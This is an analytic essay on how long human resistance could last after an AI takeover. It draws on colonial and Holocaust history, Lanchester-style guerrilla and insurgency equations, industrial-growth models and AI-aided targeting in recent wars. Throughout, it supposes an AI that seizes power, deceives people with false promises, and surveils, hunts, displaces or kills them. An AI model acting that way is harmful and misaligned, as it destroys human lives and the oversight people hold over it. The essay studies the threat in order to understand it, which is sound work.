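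Hämäläinen's case is a strong objection to the idea that a conqueror who does not need the people will remove them quickly. Several of these nations delayed settlement for generations, which is a strategic effect. But they resisted as functioning societies, not as survivors of a collapse. The Comanches had perhaps 40,000 people at their peak, a thriving economy of horses and bison, and traders who sold them guns. They and many other nations could also play rival empires against one another. By 1875, after epidemics, drought and the loss of the bison, fewer than 2,000 Comanches remained. Their history is a better guide to what states might achieve against an AI before a takeover than to what scattered people could do afterwards.

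The Seminoles of Florida are a closer match. In the Second Seminole War, from 1835 to 1842, they fought from swamps that American soldiers could hardly cross. About 1,500 soldiers died, mostly of disease, and the war cost the United States at least $30 million. The army deported some 4,000 Seminoles to what is now Oklahoma, then stopped fighting without a treaty and left several hundred in the far south of Florida. After a third war ended in 1858, perhaps 200 remained.

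These Seminoles were never defeated, and their descendants still live in Florida. They survived partly because they had made themselves hard to remove and partly because few settlers wanted the Everglades, though it is hard to say which mattered more. Their isolation ended without another war when Florida began draining the swamp for farmland in the early twentieth century. By then American courts and the public would not have accepted one, and in 1957 the federal government recognised the Seminole Tribe of Florida. Holding out therefore helped the survivors greatly, but only because the society that had defeated most of their people later changed its attitude toward them.

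### Hill peoples beyond the reach of states

*The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009), by the political scientist James C. Scott, describes people who stayed out of reach for much longer. They lived in Zomia, a highland region of about 2.5 million square kilometres that runs from central Vietnam to north-eastern India and has around 100 million inhabitants. Scott argues that many hill peoples descend from people who fled the rice-growing kingdoms in the valleys to escape taxes, conscription, slavery and epidemics. They lived in small groups that could split up and move, and they grew root crops, which can stay in the ground until needed and are tedious for a tax collector or an army to dig up.

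These people survived as independent communities for centuries because governing them cost more than it brought in. A valley kingdom's power weakened quickly on steep ground, where an army had to carry its food. Scott's critics, including the historian Victor Lieberman, doubt that the hill peoples arranged their lives to avoid the state as deliberately as he suggests, but the mountains kept the kingdoms out either way.

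The hill peoples evaded the valley kingdoms, sometimes raided them and constantly traded with them, but rarely stopped the kingdoms from holding the good land and growing richer on it. Scott says his account makes little sense for the period after about 1950, when roads, aircraft and telephones let states reach the hills. States then also began to want the hills for timber, minerals and border security.

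Zomia also differs from displacement in that the valley kingdoms were short of people, so they wanted the runaways and had little use for the mountains. Fugitives could therefore protect themselves by being hard to catch. Against an AI that wanted land, this would help less than living somewhere the AI had no use for, and people could only guess where that was.

### Whether people facing extermination resist more

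If indiscriminate violence can backfire because obedience no longer protects people, extermination should provoke the most resistance. The evidence from the Holocaust is mixed.

Between July and September 1942 the Germans deported or killed about 300,000 people from the Warsaw ghetto and met almost no armed resistance. When they came for the remaining 50,000 or so in April 1943, some 700 fighters held out for nearly a month. By then people in the ghetto knew that the trains went to a death camp, and many of the fighters had already lost their families. The fighters made up less than 2 percent of those left, which is close to Paxton's estimate for active resisters in occupied France. The comparison is rough because the fighters were armed and many of Paxton's resisters were not. Weapons were also too scarce for more people to fight, and thousands resisted deportation by hiding in bunkers.

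Some Jewish underground groups lasted while others quickly failed. In *The Phoenix Effect of State Repression* (2015), the political scientist Evgeny Finkel argues that the difference was skill learned from earlier repression. Activists whom a government had singled out learned how to recruit safely, forge papers, hide meetings and spot informers. People were much less likely to learn these skills from indiscriminate repression. According to Wieland's *The "Resister's Toolkit"* (2015), Finkel tested this on three ghettos and found that the skills helped groups stay active even under extreme violence.

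In an appendix, Finkel also reasons from the theory that lasting resistance should have been most common in eastern Poland. Jewish communists there had been hiding from the Polish police since 1919, and Zionists had to hide from the Soviet police after the Soviet Union took the region in 1939. Both groups therefore had practice and trusted contacts before the Germans arrived.

If Finkel is right, desperation does little to make up for inexperience. After a takeover, people who had run underground groups under a police state might organise fairly well, but most people in free countries would have to learn while an AI was already looking for them. If the AI struck everywhere at once, they would have little chance to practise. Even the experienced organisers' skills might not be enough, since they were meant for deceiving human police.

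People also need to know what is coming. The Germans told deportees that they were being sent to work, and many believed it because the alternative was hard to imagine. Shulman similarly told Patel that if an AI promised to treat humanity well, people would have great difficulty finding out whether the promise was true. An AI that intended to kill everyone would have good reason to make such a promise.

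Rebellion saved some Jewish prisoners who would otherwise have died. In October 1943, a captured Red Army officer led an escape of about 300 prisoners from the Sobibor death camp, and around 50 of them survived the war. In the forests of Belarus, the Bielski brothers kept a camp of about 1,200 Jews alive until the Red Army returned. These groups did not stop the killing, and the Germans sometimes responded by speeding it up. A few weeks after the Sobibor escape, they shot about 42,000 Jewish labourers in the same part of Poland, largely because they feared more revolts.

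### Where the analogy breaks down

Disease made these conquests much easier. Wolfe notes that natives died in large numbers from illnesses that settlers brought, whereas Africans had been exposed to the same illnesses for centuries. Smallpox may have killed more Dzungars than the Qing army did. Without epidemics, many of these peoples would have been more numerous and would probably have fought for longer. The historical record therefore understates how long resistance to an AI would last, unless the AI also spread disease.

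The settlers needed food just as the people they displaced did, so they took river valleys, pasture and farmland first. An AI would need electricity, minerals and somewhere to put its machines, so it might leave good farmland alone at first and build in deserts that no settler had wanted. People could then keep feeding themselves for longer than the Plains nations did, but living somewhere remote would protect them less reliably.

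Human settlers were also restrained, though often weakly. Berlin withdrew Trotha's extermination order, and governments signed treaties with Native nations, whose descendants have since enforced them in court. Settlers could also absorb people into their own society, a cruel policy that still left descendants. An AI might have no equivalent of any of this.

Finally, even conquerors who wanted the land often depended on local people to help take it. Shulman pointed out to Patel that most of the troops who overthrew the Aztec empire for Spain were local enemies of the Aztecs, and that the Spanish gradually subjugated these allies too. He added that an AI would need fewer allies if it could make each of them more powerful. The American army also relied on Native scouts, and *By, With, and Through* (Richardson 2022) follows three officers who commanded them, including Charles Gatewood. In 1886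 about 5,000 American soldiers could not catch the Apache leader Geronimo, who had fewer than 40 people with him. Gatewood went into Mexico with two Apache scouts, who found Geronimo's camp and helped persuade him to surrender. The government then sent the scouts to Florida as prisoners of war, along with Geronimo and the rest of their people.

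## Mathematical models of hunting resisters and of outgrowing them

People often object that an AI would need too many soldiers to hold down humanity. One rule of thumb is that controlling a country in revolt takes about 20 soldiers and police for every 1,000 inhabitants, or 160 million for eight billion people.

The rule comes from *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (Quinlivan, 1995), which argued that troop numbers should depend on the size of the population, because most of the troops guard people and cut insurgents off from their supporters. Ordinary American policing takes about 2.3 officers per 1,000 people. India had 5.7 soldiers and police per 1,000 in Punjab during the Sikh insurgency, and Britain had about 20 in Malaya and in Northern Ireland. Quinlivan offered these cases as illustrations and did not claim that any ratio guaranteed success. He used only 13 cases, according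 to the Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency II* (2016). But in 2006 an American field manual gave 20 per 1,000 as a minimum, and officials and journalists began to repeat that figure.

Kneece, Adesnik and colleagues (2010), in *Force Sizing for Stability Operations*, tested the rule on 41 conflicts. They estimated that a government had an even chance of success with 16 troops per 1,000 inhabitants and a 75 percent chance with 40. These estimates are generous because they counted indecisive wars as successes. Other research groups had not found the same relationship, and three governments lost with more than 50 troops per 1,000.

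The Dupuy Institute instead compared the number of troops with the number of insurgents in 83 cases since the Second World War, and found that governments with more than ten troops per insurgent nearly always won. If one person in ten thousand resisted, ten troops for each of the 800,000 resisters would require only 8 million troops. The two measures differ by a factor of 20 because they suit different policies. An AI that governed people would have to control the whole population, but it would not need to guard anyone else if it only hunted resisters.

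### What the ratio means for machines

A human army would have to be larger than 160 million, because soldiers need rest and retraining. Quinlivan calculated that if a fifth of an army is deployed at a time, on six-month tours, each soldier gets two years between tours. At that rate, keeping 160 million people on duty would take an army of 800 million. He concluded that some individual countries were already too populous for outsiders to stabilise.

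Unlike soldiers, machines don't need two years at home, though they do need maintenance. If a patrol robot took about as much industrial capacity to build as a car, today's vehicle makers, who build roughly 90 million vehicles a year, could build 160 million robots in less than two years. The AI might need far fewer, because the historical ratios count people who both watched and fought, and cameras and software could take over much of the watching. Research on the U.S. Army's website finds that a campaign needs fewer troops overall when more of them are local, so surrendered governments that kept their police at work would reduce the number further.

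The manpower objection therefore applies strongly to a human conqueror of the world but only weakly to an AI with a large robot industry. An AI that has won the war but can't yet build robots in large numbers falls between the two.

### Deitchman's guerrilla equations

To model how a hunt unfolds over time, which troop ratios don't show, military analysts use equations that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed in 1916. In his basic version, both sides can see and aim at each other, so each loses fighters in proportion to the enemy's numbers. *Lanchester Models for Irregular Warfare* (Kress, 2020) explains that this favours big armies, because doubling the number of fighters helps as much as making each of them four times as deadly.

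S. J. Deitchman adapted the equations to guerrilla war in *A Lanchester Model of Guerrilla Warfare* (1962). Let R be the number of regular soldiers and G the number of guerrillas:

dR/dt = −aG

dG/dt = −bRG

The guerrillas can see the soldiers, so each guerrilla kills soldiers at a steady rate a. The soldiers can't see the guerrillas and have to fire into the area where they might be. The rate at which they kill guerrillas therefore depends on both the number of soldiers firing and the number of guerrillas in the area, and b measures how effective this fire is.

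To find out who wins, divide the first equation by the second. G cancels, leaving dR/dG = a/(bR), or bR dR = a dG. Integrating both sides shows that bR²/2 − aG stays the same throughout the war. If it starts at zero, the two sides run down together, so the condition for parity is

bR²/2 = aG

Deitchman showed that guerrillas can defeat an army with more men and better weapons. But in his model the army's fighting strength grows with the square of its size, so an army that doubles in size can beat four times as many guerrillas.

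The equation also shows when dispersal helps the guerrillas. If they spread out over 100 times as much land, b falls to about a hundredth of its value, and the army must be ten times larger to win. *Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields* (Slavík and Švígler, 2026) studies a commander who has to divide an army among several battlefields in advance and cannot move anyone later. By its formula, an army divided this way against 100 equal and separate bands needs ten times as many soldiers as it would against the same guerrillas in one place. But if the army can fight the bands one after another, bR²/2 falls by only a small amount each time, and the total drop is the same as in one big battle. Under the optimistic argument, an AI would have to fight thousands of small wars, but this would be a serious burden only if it had to fight many of them at once.

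Terrain can strengthen defenders too. Kress describes a version of the model for a mountain pass, where the attackers advance in a column and only the front one can fire. If there are ten times as many defenders, a hundred times as many attackers are needed. The defenders of Panjshir lost this advantage when the Taliban came over the mountains.

If the guerrillas' weapons barely damage a superior AI's machines, *a* is close to zero and even a small AI force can win. The AI can also replace its losses. Kress considers a state that sends reinforcements in proportion to the number of insurgents. If the reinforcements arrive at least as fast as the insurgents can destroy them, the state's forces keep growing and the insurgency is doomed, though the civilians around it suffer enormous harm.

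Even so, the hunt could take a long time. Slavík and Švígler point out that in Deitchman's model guerrillas can wipe out an army in a finite time, but an army only gets closer and closer to wiping out the guerrillas, because the fewer remain, the harder they are to find. If the number of hunters stays constant, the number of guerrillas halves at regular intervals. Going from a million guerrillas to one takes about 20 halvings, which would be about 20 years if the number halved every year, or a century if it halved every five years.

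Those figures assume that nobody joins. If births and recruits outpace losses, the resistance grows despite the hunt. A fixed number of newcomers each year can keep it going at a low level. For example, the resistance would settle at about 1,400 people if it gained 1,000 recruits a year and the hunt would otherwise halve it annually.

These results favour persistence, but they depend on the hunters searching blindly. They also assume that the AI never gets better at searching, although it could learn from every band it found. Someone who spends twenty years avoiding machines in a forest may also have no chance to do anything else.

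### Mistaken targets and new recruits

Deitchman's soldiers waste their shots when they miss. In a real insurgency those shots may hit civilians, whose friends and relatives then join the guerrillas. Moshe Kress and Roberto Szechtman added this to the model in 2009. In their version, a share μ of the government's fire is well aimed, and the rest falls at random on a population of size P, which includes the insurgents. Each civilian casualty produces θ recruits. With c as the rate of fire per soldier, the number of insurgents changes as follows:

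dG/dt = −cR[μ + (1 − μ)G/P] + θcR(1 − μ)(1 − G/P)

The first part is the insurgents' losses and the second is their recruits. When the insurgency is small, G/P is close to zero and the equation reduces to

dG/dt ≈ cR[θ(1 − μ) − μ]

The insurgency then shrinks only if μ, the share of casualties who are insurgents, is greater than θ/(1 + θ), where θ is the number of recruits produced per civilian casualty. If two civilian casualties produce one recruit, θ is 0.5 and the threshold is one third. At that threshold, 90 casualties include 30 insurgents and 60 civilians, and the civilian casualties produce 30 replacements. Sending more soldiers does not help in this case, because they create recruits as fast as they kill insurgents.

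The short form has the same threshold as the full model, which Kress summarises. Below the threshold, the government can never eradicate the insurgency, whatever the size of the two forces. Either the government loses, or it contains the insurgency at a constant level. With θ at 0.5 and μ at 0.2, that level is a sixth of the population, an implausibly high figure and a sign of how crude the model is. Above the threshold, the government can win, but an insurgency that is already large enough still defeats it.

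In a more realistic version, μ falls as the insurgents become fewer, because they leave fewer traces. Kress (2014), in *Analytic Modeling of Insurgencies*, says that under reasonable assumptions a government with imperfect information can then never finish the insurgents off, while one with perfect information would eliminate them "in no time". He cited Afghanistan and Syria as evidence that containment is the best a government can hope for. Afghanistan's government has since fallen, in 2021, and so has Syria's, in 2024. This fits another of his results, that one kind of stalemate is fragile and can quickly turn into defeat.

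The recruitment term is the weakest part of the model. Studies of Chechnya and Vietnam reach different conclusions about whether indiscriminate violence strengthens insurgents. *The planar Lanchester model of insurgent warfare* (Aghaieebeiklavasani and Rokni Lamouki, 2025) replaces the constant θ with curves that level off or fall once the violence becomes severe, as people run out of resources or turn against the insurgents. The war can then have several balance points, and a small change in firepower may tip it from one to another. The curves can also include a fixed level of grievance that produces recruits even when the government harms no civilians. People living under an AI that had overthrown their governments might well have such a grievance.

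Kress and Szechtman also assume that the civilian population is large enough to stay constant. An AI that was killing or displacing most people would deplete the supply of recruits, so the model is of little use in that case.

#### Near-perfect sensing

Better aim makes a large difference in this model. If 90 percent of the AI's attacks hit resisters, each civilian casualty would have to produce nine recruits to keep a small resistance from shrinking. At 99 percent, each would have to produce 99. Anger over the casualties could not plausibly bring in enough recruits to replace such losses.

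But even when a sensor is right 99 percent of the time, most of the attacks it guides can hit people who aren't resisting. Suppose an AI screens eight billion people, of whom 800,000 are resisters, and classifies 99 percent of both groups correctly. It would flag 792,000 resisters and about 80 million non-resisters. Only about 1 percent of those flagged would be resisters, so an AI that attacked them all would be far below the threshold. To raise μ to one third, it could misclassify only about one non-resister in 5,000, and to raise it to 99 percent, only about one in a million.

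An AI could reach the accuracy it needs by checking each suspect several times with different kinds of evidence. If three independent checks each wrongly flag one innocent person in a hundred, all three will wrongly flag only one in a million. In practice the errors would overlap, because an innocent person who visits a relative in the resistance may look suspicious on camera, in phone records and to an informer. A model can only show how much accuracy is needed, so evidence from recent wars is needed to judge how well real systems overcome this problem.

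Mistakes also matter less to an AI that can wait or does not need public support. It could keep watching someone until it was sure that they were a resister, which human armies often lack the staff to do. In the search models Kress describes, the best order for searching possible hiding places depends partly on how much a false alarm sets the searcher back. A human army that raids the wrong house loses time and public support, while an AI that needed nothing from the inhabitants might lose mainly time.

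Accurate attacks also don't help the AI against people it hasn't found. In the model, μ is the share of fire that hits the right people, and every soldier always has something to fire at. But a resister in an unmapped cave would be safe from even a perfectly accurate weapon until the AI found the cave. Near-perfect targeting would remove the extra recruits that careless violence creates, but the length of the hunt would still depend on how quickly the AI found people.

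#### When there are more than two sides

Kress also reviews models of three-way wars. If all three sides have to commit their forces in advance, a side too weak to win can sometimes decide which of its two stronger enemies wins. If they can redirect their fire at any time, either one side is strong enough to beat the other two together or all three wear one another down. By assumption, a superior AI has already beaten everyone else, so people could decide who wins only if AIs fought one another.

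### Growth against damage

An AI might not bother to hunt resisters if it could expand faster than they could damage it. A simple equation describes this "out-produce" reply to the optimistic argument:

dK/dt = gK − sn

K is the value of the AI's industrial base, meaning its factories, power plants, computers and machines. The base grows at rate g, which equals 0.69 divided by the doubling time in years. Each of the n resisters costs the AI s a year in damage, guards and repairs.

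Growth stops when the damage equals what the base adds in a year, at a size of K* = sn/g. Below K*, the base shrinks faster and faster. Above K*, it grows, and the same amount of damage matters less each year, as American losses did during the wars on the Great Plains.

Suppose a million resisters each do $100,000 of damage a year, or $100 billion in total. The table shows K* for several doubling times, and how long this damage would delay an AI that began with $10 trillion of industry in reaching any much larger size.

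| Doubling time | K*, below which the base shrinks | Delay to a base that starts at $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $144 billion | 8 days |
| 5 years | $720 billion | 6 months |
| 10 years | $1.4 trillion | 2 years |
| 20 years | $2.9 trillion | 10 years |

The pattern matters more than the numbers, which are invented. The same resistance delays a fast-growing AI by about a week but a slow-growing one by a decade. A ten-year delay could matter strategically even though the resisters would still lose in the end, and published estimates of how fast machines could double their numbers vary widely enough to include both cases.

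The amount of industry the AI starts with matters as much as how fast it grows. An AI with only $1 trillion of industry and a doubling time of 20 years would start below K*, and the resisters would destroy its whole base in about 12 years. But a takeover gives the AI effectively all economic power, so it would probably start with far more. To stop a $100 trillion base from growing, a million resisters would each have to do about $3.5 million of damage a year if the base doubled every 20 years, and about $69 million if it doubled every year. The resisters' best chance in this model is a takeover that wrecks most of the world's industry and leaves the AI to rebuild from a small base.

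### What breaks the growth model

The model assumes that the resisters do the same amount of damage every year, however large the AI's industry becomes. A larger industry might give them more to damage, particularly if it expanded into the places where they lived. If each resister destroyed a fixed share of the industry, the AI could not outgrow them. To stop its growth, they would have to destroy the industry at a rate of about 3.5 percent a year if it doubled every 20 years, and 69 percent a year if it doubled every year. The higher rate would be hard for any scattered group to reach.

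The number of resisters would also change over time. If hunting or hunger halved it every year, the million resisters would do only about $144 billion of damage in total, however long the last of them survived. Each survivor might also do less damage per year as tools wore out and the AI learned to protect itself.

Exponential growth can't last forever. An AI would eventually run short of suitable land, minerals or energy, or it might stop expanding because it had met its goals. As g falls toward zero, K* rises, and steady damage matters again. Resisters who survived until then could matter more than they had during the period of fast growth, but they would face an enormous industry with the resources to guard itself very heavily.

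The equation's most important omission is that some parts of an economy are much harder to replace than others. It subtracts the price of whatever the resisters destroy, but if many factories depend on one scarce part, losing that part can leave them all idle. That damage is better described as a reduction in g.

Small reductions in growth add up. Suppose an AI's base doubles every year, and resisters reduce its growth rate by a tenth for ten years. The base doubles nine times instead of ten, so it ends up half as large as it would have been, and the AI is a year behind, compared with the eight days in the table. A few people who could cause such a shortage might therefore matter more than a million who could only break things that were easy to replace.

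Such a shortage might not last, because an AI could stockpile scarce parts, make them in several places or redesign its machines to do without them. It would probably also defend most heavily whatever it most needed. These precautions would take time and industry, so shortages would be most serious early on, when there were few spares. Until the AI became self-sufficient, human labour would be one of its scarce inputs, so a strike could also lower g.

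Resisters who did find a way to slow the AI's growth would make themselves worth hunting. An AI has little reason to search a mountain range for people who each cost it $100,000 a year if the search costs more than that. But if the same people were delaying its whole expansion by a year, it could justify a very expensive search.

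## Surveillance and AI-aided targeting in recent conflicts

How long a hunt for resisters takes depends mainly on how fast the hunter finds them, which can't be calculated from equations. Recent conflicts offer some evidence, because armies and police now use software to search drone footage, phone records and camera feeds for hidden people and weapons.

### Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American commanders relied heavily on the Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images and other sensor data with intelligence about enemy troops to pick out possible targets and suggest ways to strike them. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) traces Maven to a narrow 2017 Pentagon experiment that helped analysts search drone footage. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the attackers used Maven to strike more than 1,000 targets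 in the first 24 hours.

In August 2026 the American defence analyst John Arquilla argued in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* that the air war had failed anyway. He estimated that it hit an average of about 500 targets a day in its opening weeks. That is probably a little high, since the White House count of over 13,000 targets in 38 days, reported in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, averages about 340 a day. At 500 a day, people working around the clock would have just under three minutes to consider each strike. The US Air Force hopes eventually to hit 1,000 targets an hour, which would leave less than four seconds for each.

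Arquilla thinks people working at such speeds defer to the software. On the first day, a strike hit a girls' school in the city of Minab and killed at least 150 people, most of them children. American officials have told reporters that the strike was American. The school stood next to a military compound. Arquilla blames data from before the school opened, which nobody checked against recent satellite images.

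O'Connor's main argument is that bombing has rarely won a war without help on the ground, however good the targeting. NATO bombed Serbia for 78 days in 1999 but did negligible damage to the Serbian troops hiding in Kosovo. In Iran, the American commander reportedly told Washington in July that his forces had mostly run out of designated targets. Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and oil tankers in the Strait of Hormuz in late November, according to O'Connor.

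The campaign is a weaker test of AI than it appears from these numbers. According to a book review in The Spectator, the pace of attacks after the first days was about the same as in Iraq in 2003, apparently because supplies and tired crews limited it more than the speed of the data did. A superior AI flying its own aircraft would have no tired crews, though it would still need fuel and bombs.

The first day's strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, along with the defence minister, the army's chief of staff and the head of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the force that protects the regime. Iran had prepared for losing its leaders. After watching Saddam Hussein's highly centralised army fall apart in less than four weeks in 2003, its planners designed a "mosaic defence". *Mosaic Defence* (Mohan, 2026) describes 31 provincial commands, each with its own intelligence staff,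 missiles, drones and authority to act on instructions issued in advance. The Jerusalem Post quoted a deputy defence minister as saying that every commander had named successors three ranks deep.

The provincial commands kept firing after their leaders died, but Mohan, a retired Indian air force officer working from other people's reporting, says that coordinated salvos gave way to sporadic launches. Some units reportedly hit Turkey and Oman, and Iran's foreign minister explained that Tehran could not reach the units directly. In RFE/RL's *With Top Brass Dead, Iran Deploys Decentralized 'Mosaic' Strategy To Boost Defenses*, the terrorism analyst Colin Clarke predicted that scattered units would be harder to find and finish off but would have less impact, because they "won't achieve critical mass". Clausewitz made much the same point about dispersed forces.

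The Iranian state never fell, so Iran does not prove that humans can fight on without a government. On 8 March, a clerical assembly chose Khamenei's son Mojtaba to succeed him, according to ABP Live's *Who Controls Iran After Khamenei?*. Nobody outside the regime has seen him since, but Hindustan Times' *Iran is functioning without a supreme leader* describes a state that still works. Six senior officials make the main decisions together. The president has kept basic services running, although the economy shrank by 10 percent in a year. The Basij, a huge volunteer militia, holds rallies in town squares every night, and its commander has overseen nearly 700 executions this year. The provincial commands relied on stockpiles and a chain of command that this state had spent almost two decades building.

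Iran's resistance did have strategic effects. Its forces kept the Strait of Hormuz largely closed for months, and President Trump and Vice President Vance have acknowledged that the war probably contributed to their party's election defeats in November. This is close to Mack's account of how big countries lose small wars. The resistance worked because Iran could disrupt the oil trade, which its enemy cared about, and because its enemy had voters. Survivors of an AI takeover could look for a similar chokepoint in the AI's supply lines, but the AI would not answer to voters.

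### Gaza

Finding people should have been much easier in Gaza, which covers only about 365 square kilometres. Israel controlled the airspace and most of the borders, and had watched the territory closely for years. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* (2024) describes four digital tools that the Israeli military used there. One tracked mobile phones to monitor whether people had left areas under evacuation orders. Habsora ("the Gospel") produced lists of buildings to attack, Lavender rated people by their suspected links to armed groups, and "Where's Daddy?" signalled when a target was in a particular place, often the family home.

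The best-known account of Lavender is by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed unnamed intelligence officers. According to Fortune's (2024) summary of his report, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from one to 100 and at one point marked as many as 37,000 people as possible targets. Officers knew that it was right only about 90 percent of the time but usually just confirmed that the target was a man. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target, according to the extract in Longreads (2024). If a tenth of the list was wrong, about 3,700 people on it were not militants, not counting anyone near a target.

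The Israeli military rejects this account. In a statement last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) describes Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and insists that a human analyst identifies every target and a commander approves every strike. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where soldiers used the tools, so outsiders can't settle the dispute. Both sides agree that a person had to approve each strike, but they disagree about how much thought that person gave it.

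Israel killed most of the leaders of Hamas, the Islamist movement that had governed Gaza since 2007. The dead include its political chief, Ismail Haniyeh, and nearly all of its military council. Yahya Sinwar, who planned the 7 October 2023 attack that started the war, evaded the search for a year. Israeli ground troops then killed him in Rafah in October 2024 without knowing who he was. In May 2026 Israel killed the latest military chief, and The National (2026) reported that Hamas replaced him within three days. RANE (2026) noted that infighting had left the replacement unconfirmed and that Hamas's fighters had largely split into autonomous cells, even as the group tightened its hold on Gaza's two main cities.

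Estimates of losses among ordinary fighters vary widely. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *The gun or the olive branch* cites an Israeli intelligence estimate that about 9,000 of 35,000 fighters from Hamas and a smaller ally were killed. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Hamas Restructures* says Israel believes it killed more than half of Hamas's original force. Either way, Hamas found replacements, and The Times of Israel's *Israel tells US Hamas doesn't plan to disarm* reports that Israeli intelligence now estimates that Hamas has 30,000 to 40,000 operatives, which is roughly its prewar strength.

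Kress and Szechtman's model shows how little recruitment this may have taken. Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 70,000 dead by the end of 2025. If only 9,000 of the dead were fighters, one recruit for every seven civilians killed would have replaced those fighters.

Hamas has preserved its numbers much better than its ability to hurt Israel. Its new recruits learn in classrooms because Israel would bomb them if they trained in the open, and it has only a few hundred rockets left, according to *Paradoxul din Gaza*, an article in the Romanian outlet Gândul.

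Hamas has also kept control of most Gazans. According to *Three years after Oct. 7, Hamas still rules Gaza* (Ben Kimon, 2026), the Israeli military held 64 percent of Gaza in October 2026, but most Gazans lived in the rest. Hamas formally dissolved its government in July. The Washington Institute's *One Year After the Gaza Ceasefire* argues that this helped Hamas, because an informal network of officials, tax collectors and secret enforcers is harder to attack than ministries. Hamas kept control even though only 27 percent of people in Gaza supported it in an October 2026 poll.

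Hamas survived for physical and political reasons that did not stem from the targeting software. The war destroyed only about a quarter of its tunnels. *Hamas survived Israel's military assault* (Crissy and Halabi, 2026) reports that Israeli defence officials warned from the first months that Hamas would stay in power unless somebody else governed Gaza. The prime minister ruled out the Palestinian Authority, and no other candidate took over. The army also kept its ground troops out of some areas, partly because it feared for Israeli hostages there, and a US-sponsored ceasefire took effect in October 2025.

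### Myanmar

Of these conflicts, Myanmar's has the most scattered resistance. The army seized power on 1 February 2021 and killed hundreds of protesters over the next two months. People across the country then formed hundreds of small armed groups. Many started with hunting rifles and homemade guns, and a few 3D-printed plastic guns. A shadow government claims to lead them, but many local commanders make their own decisions. Ethnic armies that had been fighting the state for decades trained many of the newcomers and sold or gave them weapons.

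The resisters also bought commercial and farm drones and learned to drop bombs from them, when the army had few drones of its own. In October 2023 three ethnic armies began an offensive that made heavy use of drones and overran many towns and bases. A BBC study at the end of 2024 found that the army fully controlled only 21 percent of the country's territory, though this included most of the big cities.

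The resisters led in drones for perhaps two or three years before the army caught up. The army acquired drones and jamming equipment, largely from China and Russia, and drafted tens of thousands of men. It retook several towns in 2025. China, which wanted quiet on its border, also pressed the ethnic armies to stop fighting and return the city of Lashio.

The war in Myanmar is evidence that ordinary people can arm themselves from almost nothing and hold large areas against a state short of soldiers. But their drones came from factories abroad, which would belong to the AI after a takeover. The war also provides little evidence about AI targeting, because the army's bombing was mostly crude and often aimed at villages.

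### Xinjiang and occupied Ukraine

In Xinjiang, a region of north-western China with about 25 million inhabitants, the government combined software with very dense policing. From 2017 it interned perhaps a million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims. The police use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which pools data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits. When Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the platform's police app in 2019, it found that grounds for suspicion included using too much electricity and avoiding the neighbours. According to a leaked official bulletin, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang during one week of June 2017, and the authorities sent 15,683 of them to internment camps.

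The surveillance relied on people as well as software. The regional government built about 7,500 small police stations and advertised some 90,000 police jobs in a single year. More than a million officials took turns staying in local families' homes, where they could see things that no camera covered.

The Chinese government has reported no terrorist attacks in Xinjiang since 2017, and there is no sign of an organised armed group there. This is strong evidence that a state can make armed resistance nearly impossible, but independent reporters can't work freely in Xinjiang, so quiet resistance could easily go unnoticed. Uyghurs also had few weapons and no insurgency to begin with, only sporadic and sometimes deadly attacks. The Uyghur militants who organised did so abroad, mainly in Syria, where they fought in the civil war.

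Russia has tried something similar in the parts of Ukraine it has occupied since 2022. In a procedure known as filtration, its forces photograph and fingerprint people, question them and search their phones for messages, contacts or pictures that suggest loyalty to Ukraine. Soldiers repeat the phone checks at roadblocks and in the street. The authorities have also pushed residents to take Russian passports, and it is hard to get medical care or keep a home without one.

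Resistance has continued there anyway. In June 2022 a car bomb in Kherson killed Dmytro Savluchenko, who worked for the Russian-installed administration. People in the city told the Ukrainian army where Russian troops were, and Ukraine retook it that November. A group called Atesh has regularly announced attacks on railways and claims to have agents inside the Russian army, though outsiders can verify only some of its claims. Others only put up ribbons and leaflets. Phone searches catch people who keep incriminating material on their phones, which careful resisters soon stop doing.

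These resisters have the support of a government and its army, a great advantage that survivors of a takeover would lack. Ukrainian intelligence trains and supplies some of them, and a resident who notices an ammunition depot can report it to an army with missiles. The same observation would be almost useless to someone with nobody to report it to.

### Whether resistance survives where the stronger side holds the ground

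Judging by these conflicts, scattered resisters can survive machine targeting, but probably only where the stronger side does not hold the ground and watch everyone on it. The Americans had no army occupying Iran, Israel left most of Gaza's people under Hamas, and Myanmar's army lacked the soldiers to hold the countryside. In Xinjiang, where officials were everywhere, armed resistance disappeared from view.

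Occupied Ukraine complicates this, since Russia holds the ground there and people still resist, though in secret and in small numbers. Russia watches them less closely than China watches Uyghurs, and it is fighting a large war at the same time. Unlike Uyghurs, Ukrainians also have a friendly army nearby and a realistic hope that it will return. These five cases are too few and too different to separate the effect of dense policing from that of outside help.

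Most people who lived in the part of Gaza now under Israeli control have left, so Israel has seldom had to tell militants from civilians there. That makes the area a weak example of success through holding ground. An AI that wanted land could also empty it of people, on a larger scale, without watching anyone very closely.

If defeating resistance takes dense control, resisters are safe only while no one has the resources to apply it everywhere. China used enormous numbers of police and officials to control Xinjiang's 25 million people, and no human state could do that to the whole world. An AI with enough robots might be able to. Shulman had roughly this in mind when he argued that cameras and microphones could cover everyone.

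Gaza is probably the most relevant case for judging whether human resistance could persist against an AI that hunted it, and it is moderately encouraging. Tens of thousands of fighters outlasted two years of intense searching and bombing in an area smaller than many cities. The world's land area is about 400,000 times larger than Gaza's.

### Why a superior AI might do much better

The software in these conflicts finds targets, but people decide what the war is for and whether more strikes would help win it. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of attacks with victory. If he is right, the disappointing results in Iran were largely a failure of human strategy, whereas a superior AI would presumably plan the whole campaign itself.

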